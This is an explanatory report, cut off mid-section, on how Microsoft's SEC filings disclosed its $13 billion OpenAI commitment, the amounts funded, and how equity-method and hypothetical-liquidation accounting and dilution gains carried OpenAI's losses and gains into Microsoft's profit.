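# How Microsoft's SEC filings disclosed its $13 billion OpenAI commitment and the amounts funded

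## What did Microsoft say it had committed to OpenAI, and how much had it paid?

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2019. For most of that time OpenAI was a private company that published no accounts, so outsiders learned much of what they know about the money between the two from Microsoft. Because Microsoft's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, US law requires it to file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Microsoft says in these reports that it has agreed to put a total of $13 billion into OpenAI, which is its funding commitment. It had provided $11.9 billion of this, the funded amount, as of 30 June 2026.

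A listed company files a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its accounting year. An accounting firm reviews the figures but does not audit them. After the fourth quarter, the company files a 10-K, which covers the whole year and contains audited accounts. Both reports include notes that explain the numbers, and Microsoft has disclosed the size of its OpenAI commitment in Note 1, on accounting policies.

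Microsoft's fiscal year runs from 1 July to 30 June and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. July to September 2024 is therefore the first quarter of fiscal 2025, and the *FY27 Q1* results that Microsoft announced on 28 October 2026 cover July to September 2026. Any figure dated 30 June comes from a 10-K.

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. It invested again in 2021 without disclosing the amount, which press reports later put at about $2 billion. In January 2023 it announced a third investment, spread over several years, which the press put at $10 billion. The three sums add up to $13 billion, a total newspapers were using well before Microsoft reported it in a 10-Q.

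### The first mention of $13 billion

The Business section of Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2024), filed in July 2024 for fiscal 2024, describes a "long-term partnership" with OpenAI. Microsoft wrote that it used OpenAI's models across its consumer and enterprise products, and that Azure, its cloud computing service, was the exclusive provider for all of OpenAI's workloads. The passage contains no dollar amount and does not mention a shareholding. Microsoft did say that it had increased its investments in specialized supercomputing systems to speed up OpenAI's research, but these investments were spending on computers for OpenAI to use, not purchases of a share in the company.

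On 30 October 2024, Microsoft filed its *Form 10-Q* (2024) for the quarter that ended on 30 September. In Note 1, it said it had an investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, and had made "total funding commitments of $13 billion". OpenAI Global, LLC was the for-profit company, under OpenAI's nonprofit parent, in which outside investors held their interests. Microsoft said it accounted for the investment under the equity method, in which an investor records its share of another company's profit or loss as its own.

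The two sentences are on page 9, at the end of a paragraph about variable interest entities, which are companies in which voting rights alone do not settle who is in control. An investor is the "primary beneficiary" of such a company if it directs the activities that matter most to the company's results and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. Microsoft concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary of any such company it had invested in. It therefore does not combine OpenAI's accounts with its own, so Microsoft's totals do not include OpenAI's revenue, costs or cash.

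A commitment is a promise to provide money, so its size does not show how much has been paid. Microsoft's October 2024 paragraph gave neither the sum it had paid nor the percentage of OpenAI it held. Its balance sheet for 30 September 2024 lists "Commitments and contingencies" with no amount, and the $15.8 billion under "Equity and other investments" combines many holdings. Even a separate line for OpenAI would not have revealed the payments, because under the equity method the recorded value of a holding changes with the other company's profits and losses as well as with new money. The cash flow statement shows $1.6 billion of investment purchases for the quarter but does not list OpenAI separately.

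On 2 October 2024, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors, reportedly including about $750 million from Microsoft. Microsoft's quarter had ended two days earlier, so a payment made in October would fall in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and could not appear in the cash flows or balances in the 10-Q filed at the end of that month.

It is harder to tell whether the $750 million counts towards the $13 billion. If Microsoft had added it to an existing $13 billion commitment, the total in later reports should have risen to about $13.75 billion, but it did not. The wording fits three explanations. Microsoft may have paid the $750 million out of money it had already promised, it may have included the new sum in the total by the time it filed on 30 October, or it may treat the purchase as separate from its "funding commitments" and leave it out of that line.

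### The funded amounts

A year later, Microsoft first disclosed how much of the commitment it had paid. Page 9 of its 10-Q for July to September 2025 repeated the $13 billion figure and added "of which $11.6 billion has been funded", a clause Windows Central quoted in *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. The funded amount was $11.7 billion at 31 December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026). A commentary on Bubbles cited $11.8 billion at 31 March 2026, from page 9 of that quarter's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives $11.9 billion at 30 June 2026, the only one of the four amounts to have been fully audited.

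| Date | Funding commitment | Funded amount | Unpaid remainder | Stated stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | $13 billion | not given | unknown | not given |
| 30 September 2025 | $13 billion | $11.6 billion | $1.4 billion | 32.5%, leaving out recent funding rounds; about 27% after the October 2025 recapitalization |
| 31 December 2025 | $13 billion | $11.7 billion | $1.3 billion | about 27% |
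| 31 March 2026 | $13 billion | $11.8 billion | $1.2 billion | about 27% |
| 30 June 2026 | $13.0 billion | $11.9 billion | $1.1 billion | about 25% |

The remainders are approximate because they are calculated from rounded numbers. Microsoft gives the funded amount to the nearest $100 million, and its 2026 10-K gives the commitment to the same precision, as "$13.0 billion" rather than the earlier "$13 billion". The remainder at 30 June 2026 was therefore between about $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion. Microsoft had paid 89% of the commitment by September 2025 and just under 92% by June 2026.

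Over the nine months between those dates, the funded amount grew by $0.3 billion, or $100 million a quarter. At that pace, Microsoft would finish paying around March 2029. This is a loose extrapolation because the reported figures are rounded, and the date could be as early as mid-2028 or as late as the end of 2030. The paragraph on OpenAI in the 2026 10-K contains no timetable for the rest of the money and no conditions that OpenAI must meet to receive it.

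Microsoft must have paid much faster before September 2025. If press reports were right that the 2019 and 2021 investments totaled about $3 billion, Microsoft paid at least $8.6 billion of the $11.6 billion between the January 2023 deal and the end of September 2025. That averages nearly $800 million a quarter over eleven quarters, about eight times the recent rate. The filings don't show whether Microsoft paid the money evenly or in a few large amounts. The recent payments may also have been uneven, since rounding could produce the steps of exactly $100 million.

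The first funded amount Microsoft disclosed also limits how much it could have paid a year earlier, a figure missing from its October 2024 filing. Unless OpenAI had returned money in the meantime, Microsoft had paid no more by 30 September 2024 than by 30 September 2025, so at least $1.4 billion of the $13 billion was still unpaid when the commitment first appeared in a 10-Q.

### The size of the stake

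The published percentages for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI date from October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalization. OpenAI formed a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and reset its investors' stakes. Microsoft's stake fell from 32.5% to about 27%, Neowin reported in *Microsoft posts $27.7 billion profit in Q1 FY2026*.

The two percentages are calculated differently. When the companies announced the deal, they said the 32.5% excluded the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The 27% counts all owners, including investors who bought in through those rounds. Some of the 5.5-percentage-point drop, and perhaps all of it, therefore reflects investors who had already bought in, rather than anything Microsoft gave up in the October negotiations.

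Both figures are on an as-converted basis, meaning they count every interest that could turn into ordinary shares as if it had already done so. Companies like OpenAI raise money through several kinds of interest with different rights, and this method puts them on one scale. The figures don't measure what Microsoft would receive if OpenAI closed down and paid out its assets, because Microsoft states in the 2026 10-K that its liquidation rights and priorities differ from its underlying ownership interest.

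By 30 June 2026 the stake had fallen to about 25%. Microsoft attributes the decline over the fiscal year to the recapitalization and "other funding activity", neither of which implies that it sold shares. If Microsoft owned 27 of OpenAI's 100 shares and OpenAI issued eight new ones to other investors, Microsoft would still own 27 shares, but out of 108, so its stake would be 25%. Microsoft's accounts can even show a profit from such a change, called a dilution gain. The funded amount rose from $11.7 billion to $11.9 billion in the first half of 2026 while the stake fell, so readers can't calculate one from the other.

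Microsoft's stake in OpenAI continued to fall over the summer. Microsoft filed its 10-Q for July to September 2026 on 28 October, and TecStudio's *Microsoft revela receita de US$ 10 bilhões com OpenAI em um trimestre* (2026), a Brazilian news report on that filing, puts the stake at about 24%. Headlines focused on the $10 billion of revenue that Microsoft drew from OpenAI in the quarter, which Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, compared with the revenue of Microsoft's older businesses. TecStudio does not report an updated funded amount, so it is unclear from its article whether Microsoft's payments stayed at $100 million over those three months.

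### Committed, invested, funded

Many accounts of the partnership say Microsoft "has invested $13 billion" in OpenAI, which overstated the amount it had paid by $1.4 billion (12%) in September 2025 and by $1.1 billion (9%) in June 2026. The figure is defensible as a description of the deal's size, since people often speak of an investment at its full agreed value from the day the parties sign.

Some versions go further, such as TecStudio's statement in October 2026 that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. Adding the reported $750 million purchase from October 2024 to the $13 billion commitment could produce such a figure. But if that purchase was separate from the commitment, Microsoft had paid only about $12.65 billion by 30 June 2026. For TecStudio's statement to be true of payments, Microsoft would have had to pay much faster after June.

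The unpaid remainder is small for Microsoft, whose revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was $92.3 billion, or about $1 billion a day. The remainder is therefore roughly one day's sales. It matters more to anyone working out how much OpenAI has received, or how much it can still draw from Microsoft under the existing agreement, because a reader who thinks the $13 billion has already been spent will wrongly conclude that no more money is due.

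"Funded" is a better word here than "invested", but it can include credit that OpenAI spends on Azure as well as cash. Press reports since 2023 have described a large part of the investment as Azure credit, but the published clause gives only a total, with no split. OpenAI can use cash for salaries or for computing from another supplier, while Azure credit buys only Microsoft's services. A dollar of credit costs Microsoft whatever it spends on supplying a dollar's worth of computing, which may not be a dollar.

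The filings also do not show when Microsoft provided most of the money. Each funded amount is a running total since the first investment, and Note 1 does not show how much Microsoft provided in 2019, in 2021 or in any quarter before the autumn of 2025. An analyst calculating Microsoft's return, for example, needs to know when each part was invested, but for the first $11.6 billion the filings give only the date by which all of it had been provided.

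## How does OpenAI's profit or loss enter Microsoft's accounts?

OpenAI's results enter Microsoft's accounts through the equity method, one of three treatments that US accounting rules provide for a stake in another company. The choice depends mainly on how much say the investor has in running the company. According to TXCPA's *Joint Ventures and Equity Method Accounting* (2025), a training text for Texas accountants, an investor consolidates a company it controls, uses the equity method for one it significantly influences, and uses fair value when it has less influence. Deloitte's *Chapter 1 — Overview*, part of its guide to the subject, links these treatments to topics 810, 323 and 321, respectively, of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), the official collection of US accounting rules.

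An investor that consolidates a company adds all of the company's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own, then shows separately the portion that belongs to other owners. Under the equity method, the investor records the investment as one asset and reports its share of the company's profit or loss. Under fair value, it records the stake at its current price and counts any change as a gain or loss. Microsoft uses a variant of fair value for some of its stakes in private companies, many of which have no quoted price. It records the cost and adjusts it only when a similar share sells at a different price or when the stake has lost value. Microsoft reported in its fiscal 2026 10-K that it held $12.4 billion of investments recorded this way on 30 June 2026.

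Under ASC 323, an investor with at least 20% of a company's voting shares is presumed to have significant influence unless evidence shows otherwise. Board seats, a role in setting policy and large transactions between the two companies can also indicate significant influence. Investors in limited liability companies, such as OpenAI Global, LLC, generally use the equity method if they have significant influence, according to TXCPA. Microsoft's published stake has always been above 20%, but the published percentages include convertible interests and do not measure voting power.

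Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Microsoft discloses both figures because OpenAI, as an equity-method investment, is a "related party" under the accounting rule ASC 850. The equity method lets Microsoft keep the $24.1 billion in its revenue, whereas consolidating OpenAI would require it to remove sales between the two companies. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are also a cost to OpenAI, so they increase OpenAI's loss, and Microsoft records its share of that loss further down its income statement.

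### The test for control

An investor can control a company without owning most of its votes, for instance through a contract. The rules therefore include a separate test for variable interest entities (VIEs), under which a primary beneficiary must have both power over the company's main activities and significant exposure to its losses or gains. Microsoft described the test in the same words in its September 2024 10-Q and its fiscal 2026 10-K, and concluded in both that it was not the primary beneficiary of any VIE.

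Microsoft states that conclusion for the whole group and does not explain how it applied the test to OpenAI. Microsoft had promised $13 billion and was recording losses in the billions, so it could hardly deny having significant exposure. Its conclusion therefore probably rests on a lack of power over OpenAI. Microsoft supplies money and computing, but OpenAI's own board and managers decide which models to train and which products to sell.

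### Payments, losses and the zero floor

An investment's carrying amount is the value at which the investor lists it among its assets. Suppose an investor pays $5 billion for a stake in a company. Its cash falls by $5 billion and the carrying amount starts at $5 billion, with no effect on profit. If the company then makes a loss and the investor's share is $2 billion, the investor records a $2 billion loss and lowers the carrying amount to $3 billion. No cash moves, because the investor already paid for the stake. The investor's share of a profit would raise the carrying amount and add to its income, again without any cash. A dividend would raise the investor's cash and lower the carrying amount by the same sum.

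Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in other income (expense), net, which comes below operating income. That share therefore affects net income but not the $45.9 billion of operating income that Microsoft announced for July to September 2026. The cash flow statement starts from net income, so Microsoft reverses these entries there. It added back $2.1 billion of net losses on investments and derivatives for October to December 2024. For the same quarter of 2025, when OpenAI's recapitalization produced a large gain, it deducted $9.9 billion. Both amounts cover other investments as well as OpenAI.

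Under ASC 323, an investor normally stops recording losses when the carrying amount reaches zero, because it can lose no more than it has invested. If the investor in the example next had a $4 billion share of losses, it would record $3 billion and track the other $1 billion without recording it. It would resume recording its share of profits only after later profits had offset that $1 billion.

The rule has an exception for an investor that has guaranteed the company's debts or committed itself to further funding. Such an investor still has more to lose, so it continues recording losses after its investment reaches zero and shows the excess as a liability. If the investor in the example had made a binding promise to pay in another $500 million, it would record $3.5 billion of the $4 billion in losses. The unpaid part of Microsoft's commitment, $1.1 billion at 30 June 2026, could extend its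 recorded losses in the same way. How much would count depends on the terms of the promise, which Microsoft does not describe in its note on OpenAI.

Microsoft may have come close in 2025 to the limit on the OpenAI losses it could record. All its equity-method investments together were carried at $6.0 billion on 30 June 2025, and its figures imply a loss of about $4.1 billion on OpenAI over the next three months. Unless Microsoft paid in a large sum that summer, OpenAI's carrying amount was no more than about $2 billion by the end of September. A second loss of that size would have exceeded the combined total of the carrying amount and the $1.4 billion of Microsoft's commitment that was still unpaid, but the recapitalization in October raised the carrying amount.

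### Hypothetical liquidation at book value

If every owner holds the same kind of share, an investor with 40% of a company takes 40% of its loss. But owners can agree on one split for profits and losses, another for cash from operations and a third for liquidation proceeds. The rules reproduced in Deloitte's *Equity Method Earnings and Losses* allow for this, and for splits that change on a set date or after a set event.

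An investor cannot use the stated profit shares if the owners would divide the cash on some other basis. It must instead work out how a rise or fall in the company's net assets would change the cash it receives, both over the company's life and on liquidation. The audit firm PwC cites this rule from ASC 970, the topic on real estate, and describes hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV) as a common way to apply it. PwC adds that HLBV is neither an accounting principle nor an elective policy.

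Under HLBV, the investor assumes that on the last day of the period the company turns its assets into cash at their book value, pays its debts and divides the rest among its owners in order of priority. The investor's profit or loss is the change since the last calculation in the amount it would receive, adjusted for money it has paid in or taken out.

In another invented example, an investor owns 40% of a company. If the company closes, the investor can take the first $10 billion or 40% of the net assets, whichever is more. The company's net assets fall from $20 billion to $14 billion in one year and to $6 billion in the next.

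| Company's net assets | What the investor would receive | Investor's loss under HLBV | Investor's loss at a flat 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | – | – |
| $14 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| $6 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |

In the first year the other owners bear the whole $6 billion loss, because the company could still pay the investor its $10 billion. By the end of the second year only $6 billion is left. The investor would get all of it, $4 billion less than a year earlier. If the company then lost its last $6 billion, the investor would bear the entire loss, rather than the $2.4 billion it would bear at a flat 40%.

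Microsoft uses hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV) because its liquidation rights and priorities differ from its ownership share. Its share of OpenAI's loss in a given quarter may therefore be well above or below its ownership percentage. Microsoft does not describe the liquidation rights in its note on OpenAI, so readers cannot repeat the calculation from the note.

Microsoft appears to have first named HLBV in its 10-Q for October to December 2025. The accounting policy note in its September 2024 10-Q mentions only the equity method. The passage that Windows Central quoted from the September 2025 10-Q also mentions only that method, and adds that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's income or loss goes into other income. Microsoft may have used HLBV before naming it, so the new wording does not prove that the calculation changed.

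### Dilution gains

An investor can also record a gain when the company it has invested in sells new shares to other investors. Under ASC 323, the investor treats the drop in its ownership percentage as if it had sold part of its stake, and includes the resulting gain or loss in its income.

A hypothetical company has $10 billion of net assets, and all its shares carry the same rights. An investor that owns 32.5% has a claim on $3.25 billion. Other investors then pay the company $20 billion for new shares, which raises its net assets to $30 billion and cuts the first investor's stake to 27%. That investor's claim is now $8.1 billion, so it records a dilution gain of $4.85 billion, although it sold no shares.

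The existing investor records a gain because the new investors paid far more than book value for their shares. They received about 17% of the company for $20 billion, which values the whole company at about $118 billion. The existing investor would have recorded no gain if they had paid exactly book value, and a loss if they had paid less.

A dilution gain does not bring the stake up to its market price. At the price the new investors paid, 27% of the company would be worth nearly $32 billion, about four times the $8.1 billion claim. The equity method follows the company's book net assets, so a higher share price alone does not raise the stake's carrying amount. A lower price can lead Microsoft to write the stake down if there are sufficient signs that it is worth less than that amount.

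Microsoft's gain from the October 2025 recapitalization does not follow this simple arithmetic, because Microsoft uses HLBV and the deal reset investors' interests in OpenAI. Microsoft records both dilution gains and its share of OpenAI's losses in other income. A positive figure for a quarter can therefore include a loss from OpenAI's business and a larger gain from a change in OpenAI's ownership.

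### The reporting lag and the carrying amounts

Microsoft needs OpenAI's results before it can record its share of them. Under the policy in its December 2025 10-Q, Microsoft may record equity-method investments up to three months late when it cannot get sufficient financial information in time. Microsoft does not say whether it does this for OpenAI. If it used the full three months, its results for October to December would include its share of OpenAI's results for July to September.

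Even when there is a lag, Microsoft records events that materially affect its accounts in the quarter they happen. It recorded the gain from the October 2025 recapitalization in its October to December results. If a lag applied to OpenAI, those results combined the gain with OpenAI's operating results from an earlier period.

The note on investments gives only a combined carrying amount for all of Microsoft's equity-method investments, so each total in the table is an upper limit for OpenAI's part.

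| Date | All equity-method investments | "Equity and other investments" on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | $6.0 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 30 September 2024 | $6.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 30 June 2025 | $6.0 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $11.5 billion | $21.2 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $12.0 billion | $36.3 billion |

The equity-method total was the same in June 2025 as in June 2024, although Microsoft recorded $4.8 billion of net losses on OpenAI during that year. New money or gains of roughly that size must have offset the losses, most likely further payments to OpenAI. The total then rose by $5.5 billion in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's net gain on OpenAI in those six months was $5.9 billion, enough to explain the increase without any new payments.

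The much larger increase in the balance sheet line in the first half of 2026, $15 billion, came mostly from debt securities and from stakes that Microsoft carries at adjusted cost. Equity-method investments rose by only $0.5 billion, so OpenAI's carrying amount contributed little to the increase.

Microsoft and OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion when they announced the recapitalization in October 2025. At the end of that December, Microsoft carried the stake in its accounts at no more than $11.5 billion.

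## How much did OpenAI subtract from or add to Microsoft's profit?

OpenAI reduced Microsoft's pre-tax profit by $10.3 billion between July 2023 and September 2025. In the next quarter, when OpenAI completed its recapitalization, Microsoft recorded a gain of nearly the same size. Microsoft published many of these figures a year or more after the periods they cover.

### The first figures, in October 2024

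In its 10-Q for July to September 2024, Microsoft reported an expense of $683 million under "Other, net", a component of other income (expense), net, up from $137 million a year earlier. Microsoft wrote that the line mainly reflected losses on equity-method investments, "including OpenAI", but gave no separate amount for OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the company had already been including OpenAI's effect in other income and expense, and had now decided to name OpenAI so that investors could understand the impact.

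A year later, in its earnings release for July to September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported separately that OpenAI had reduced its profit for the same quarter of 2024 by $523 million after tax. Figures in a later 10-Q imply a pre-tax loss of $688 million for the 2024 quarter, $5 million more than the whole "Other, net" expense. OpenAI therefore accounted for essentially all of that expense, and any other items in the line roughly canceled each other out.

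Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, warned analysts in October 2024 that the effect would grow. She forecast other income and expense of roughly minus $1.5 billion for October to December, mainly because of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's expected loss. The actual figure was minus $2.3 billion, according to the comparison figures in Microsoft's results for the same quarter of 2025 (Microsoft, 2026).

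The shortfall came mainly from write-downs of Microsoft's equity investments, not from OpenAI. The write-downs totaled $853 million that quarter, and Microsoft recorded them outside "Other, net". Without them, other income and expense would have been about minus $1.4 billion, close to the forecast. OpenAI accounted for a loss of $1.24 billion, which fits Hood's description of it as the main part of a $1.5 billion expense.

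### Losses and gains by period

The amounts below are in millions of dollars, except per-share amounts. A minus sign means OpenAI reduced Microsoft's profit. The last column compares the after-tax effect with what Microsoft's net income would have been without it.

| Period | Effect before tax | Effect after tax | Per share | Change in net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiscal 2024** | −1,482 | −1,126 | −$0.15 | −1.3% |
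| July–September 2024 | −688† | −523 | −$0.07 | −2.1% |
| October–December 2024 | −1,236 | −939 | −$0.12 | −3.7% |
| January–March 2025 | about −770‡ | −583 | −$0.08 | −2.2% |
| April–June 2025 | about −2,070‡ | −1,575 | −$0.21 | −5.5% |
| **Fiscal 2025** | −4,763 | −3,620 | −$0.49 | −3.4% |
| July–September 2025 | −4,061† | −3,086 | −$0.41 | −10.0% |
| October–December 2025 | +9,978 | +7,583 | +$1.02 | +24.6% |
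| January–March 2026 | about −20‡ | −14 | $0.00 | 0.0% |
| April–June 2026 | about +630‡ | +480 | +$0.07 | +1.4% |
| **Fiscal 2026** | +6,530 | +4,963 | +$0.67 | +3.9% |
| July–September 2026 | about +270‡ | +207 | +$0.03 | +0.6% |

Figures marked † equal Microsoft's six-month total minus one quarter's amount. Those marked ‡ are estimates that assume a 24% tax rate, which Microsoft applied to OpenAI's effect in all three fiscal years. The percentages in the last column are calculated. The other amounts come directly from Microsoft's releases and filings.

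The loss for July to September 2025 was about twice that of the previous quarter and six times that of a year earlier. On the earnings call, Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, suggested that $4.1 billion was too large to be only Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, and asked whether the accounting had changed. Hood answered that the whole increase came from Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI's losses, according to Microsoft's (2025) transcript. She added that the new agreement with OpenAI, announced the day before, had not affected the quarter.

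On that call, Hood also said that future forecasts would exclude OpenAI, because she expected its conversion to a public benefit corporation and the continuing partnership to cause "increased volatility". She forecast other income of roughly $100 million for October to December 2025, excluding OpenAI. The actual result was minus $7 million without OpenAI and almost $10 billion with it.

The effects were much smaller in 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported an after-tax loss of $14 million for January to March, too little to change earnings per share. Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $480 million for April to June and a gain of $207 million for July to September, when its net income was $36.6 billion.

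### How the disclosure became more exact

In its 10-K for fiscal 2025, filed in July 2025, Microsoft reported an "Other, net" expense of $4.7 billion, up from $1.3 billion the year before. *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*, a Tom's Hardware article that drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, said the filing never mentioned OpenAI in connection with this expense.

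That is incorrect, because Microsoft used the phrase "including OpenAI" twice to explain the line, once in management's discussion of the results and once in the notes to the accounts. Tom's Hardware was right that Microsoft gave no breakdown, so readers of the 10-K could tell that OpenAI had contributed to the $4.7 billion but not how much.

Three months later, Microsoft began publishing OpenAI's after-tax effect in its earnings releases, with the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. Its 10-Q for October to December 2025 also gave the pre-tax effect for the quarter and the half-year. The fiscal 2026 10-K, filed in July 2026, gave the effect before tax, after tax and per share for three full years. The fiscal 2024 loss of $1.5 billion thus appeared in an annual report two years after that year ended. The three-year table is in management's discussion, outside the audited financial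 statements.

Outsiders previously had to use "Other, net" to approximate OpenAI's effect. With the separate figures, they can also check how accurate that approximation was.

| Period | "Other, net" | OpenAI's effect before tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | −$1.32 billion | −$1.48 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | −$4.73 billion | −$4.76 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | +$4.72 billion | +$6.53 billion | $1.81 billion |

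Using "Other, net" to approximate OpenAI's effect worked well for fiscal 2025 and fairly well for fiscal 2024, but it would have missed more than a quarter of the fiscal 2026 gain. The approximation was already inaccurate in July to September 2025, when the line showed an expense of $4.9 billion and OpenAI's effect was a loss of $4.1 billion. Other equity-method companies also contribute to the line, and Microsoft says only that OpenAI's effect falls "primarily" within it, so some of that effect may be in other lines, such as gains on investments or derivatives.

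### Why the fiscal 2026 gain does not show an OpenAI profit

OpenAI reduced Microsoft's pre-tax income by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and added $6.5 billion to it in fiscal 2026, a swing of $11.3 billion. Microsoft attributes the fiscal 2026 increase primarily to the dilution gain from the recapitalization, a type of gain it can record even if OpenAI is losing money.

The quarterly figures support this explanation. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $10.0 billion in the quarter of the recapitalization. Without that quarter, fiscal 2026 would have been another year of losses, with a total loss of $3.4 billion. Microsoft recorded a loss of $4.1 billion in July to September 2025 and a net gain of about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

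Microsoft has not published the dilution gain separately. The $10.0 billion is a net figure that combines the gain with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's results and any other effects of its investment. If Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss had again been about $4 billion, for example, the dilution gain would have been about $14 billion. GeekWire described the $7.6 billion after-tax figure as a one-time gain from the recapitalization. The recapitalization was the main cause, but that figure also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's results.

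Microsoft deducted $2.4 billion of tax on the gain to reach the $7.6 billion. Its effective tax rate for the quarter was 20%, up from 18% a year earlier, partly because it recorded deferred tax (tax it expects to pay later) on the dilution gain.

The small effects since January 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have come close to breaking even, or it may have had large losses that barely affected Microsoft's profit. Microsoft's stake shrank in the first half of 2026 as OpenAI raised more money, and further dilution gains may have offset Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. Other owners may also have borne most of the losses under hypothetical liquidation at book value. Readers can't tell which explanation is correct because Microsoft publishes only the net effect.

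### Recorded losses and the money provided

Microsoft recorded pre-tax losses on OpenAI of $1.48 billion in fiscal 2024, $4.76 billion in fiscal 2025 and $4.06 billion in July to September 2025. These losses total $10.3 billion, or 89% of the $11.6 billion Microsoft had provided to OpenAI by the end of September 2025.

The $10.3 billion of losses reduced the recorded value of a stake Microsoft had already paid for, so they were not additional spending. The effect of the largest OpenAI loss, $4.1 billion, appears on the balance sheet, where "Equity and other investments" fell by $3.9 billion between June and September 2025, although that line includes many other holdings.

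The $10.3 billion excludes any losses before July 2023, for which Microsoft has published no separate OpenAI figure. These may have been small in fiscal 2023, when the whole "Other, net" expense was $223 million, but gains on other holdings could have offset a larger OpenAI loss. That expense also does not cover 2019 to 2022. The $1.3 billion difference between the payments and the losses is therefore not a reliable measure of the value left in Microsoft's accounts.

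The gain in the recapitalization quarter offset almost all of the recorded losses. Across fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, the losses and gains add up to a net gain of $285 million before tax, or $217 million after tax. Microsoft's net income over those three years was $323.7 billion, so OpenAI's effect was less than 0.1% of it. The effect was much larger in individual quarters, with OpenAI reducing profit by 10% in one quarter and increasing it by 25% in the next.

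None of these sums measures Microsoft's return on its investment. On the October 2025 call, when Microsoft reported the largest quarterly loss from OpenAI, chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. He was referring to the estimated market value of the stake, which the equity method does not record.

### Microsoft's results without OpenAI

Since October 2025, Microsoft has reported its net income and earnings per share both with and without gains and losses on OpenAI. The figures that include them follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules. Microsoft says that the non-GAAP figures, which exclude them, give investors more insight into its performance and "help clarify trends", but that they should not replace the GAAP results or be considered superior to them.

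The last two quarters of 2025 show why the adjustment is useful.

| Quarter | Net income under GAAP | Growth on a year earlier | Net income without OpenAI | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $27.7 billion | 12% | $30.8 billion | 22% |
| October–December 2025 | $38.5 billion | 60% | $30.9 billion | 23% |

Microsoft's GAAP profit rose by $10.7 billion from one quarter to the next, but without OpenAI it barely changed, which better describes Microsoft's own business. Excluding OpenAI raised the first quarter's profit and lowered the second's, so Microsoft did not use the measure only when it was flattering. But Microsoft introduced it in the quarter with the largest loss from OpenAI, when excluding that loss raised the reported growth rate by ten percentage points. For all of fiscal 2026, net income grew by 31% under GAAP and by 22% without OpenAI.

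The adjusted results leave out gains and losses on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI but keep the profit Microsoft makes from OpenAI as a customer, including whatever it earned on $24.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026. They therefore do not show what Microsoft would earn if OpenAI did not exist, and comparing the two sets of results does not show how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI.

Microsoft's adjusted figures also include gains on other AI companies. In April to June 2026, they included a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Microsoft listed the gain in the release among several unusual items that together added $0.27 to earnings per share compared with its forecast. Adjusted earnings were $4.74 a share, up 23% from a year earlier. Without the $0.27, they would have been $4.47, up 16%.

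## What did analysts conclude, and were they right?

Analysts and journalists usually found the right passages in Microsoft's filings, but several misread the figures, and a few reported a gain as a loss. Most errors came from confusing pre-tax and after-tax amounts, or from assuming that Microsoft carries its OpenAI stake at market value.

### Was Microsoft's earlier support "soft money"?

Microsoft wrote only of a "partnership" with OpenAI in its July 2024 annual report, but three months later it described an equity-method investment. Francine McKenna, an accounting expert who writes the newsletter The Dig, commented on the new wording within hours of the filing, in Business Insider's *Microsoft hints at a big change to its OpenAI investments* (2024). She thought it suggested that Microsoft's earlier support had consisted of "soft money", such as discounts or credits for services, and internal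 spending too small to require disclosure. She thought it also suggested that Microsoft had recently bought shares in OpenAI or rights to them.

A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the added detail was "not due to a change in our partnership or investment in OpenAI", according to Li (2024), in *Microsoft Expects $1.5 Billion Loss in Q4 from Equity Stake in OpenAI*.

Later figures support the spokesperson. In its fiscal 2026 10-K, Microsoft reported $1.5 billion of net losses on OpenAI for fiscal 2024 and attributed its OpenAI results for all three years shown primarily to an equity-method investment. Microsoft therefore already held such a stake before July 2024, when it still described only a partnership. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round cannot explain the new wording either, because Microsoft recorded a loss of about $700 million on OpenAI for the quarter that ended two days before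 OpenAI announced the round.

McKenna may still have been right that much of the earlier support came as credits, since Microsoft does not divide the funded amount into cash and Azure credit. But credits do not rule out an ownership stake in OpenAI, because Microsoft could have received one in return for promised computing. A simpler explanation for the late disclosure is that the losses were growing and Microsoft expected them to increase again.

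Li made a different mistake, writing that Microsoft had put in $13 billion by 30 September 2024. At least $1.4 billion of that was still unpaid.

### How much did OpenAI lose in July to September 2025?

A year later, outsiders could estimate OpenAI's total loss from the loss Microsoft recorded on its stake. If Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's loss equal to its ownership percentage, dividing Microsoft's recorded loss by that percentage gives the total.

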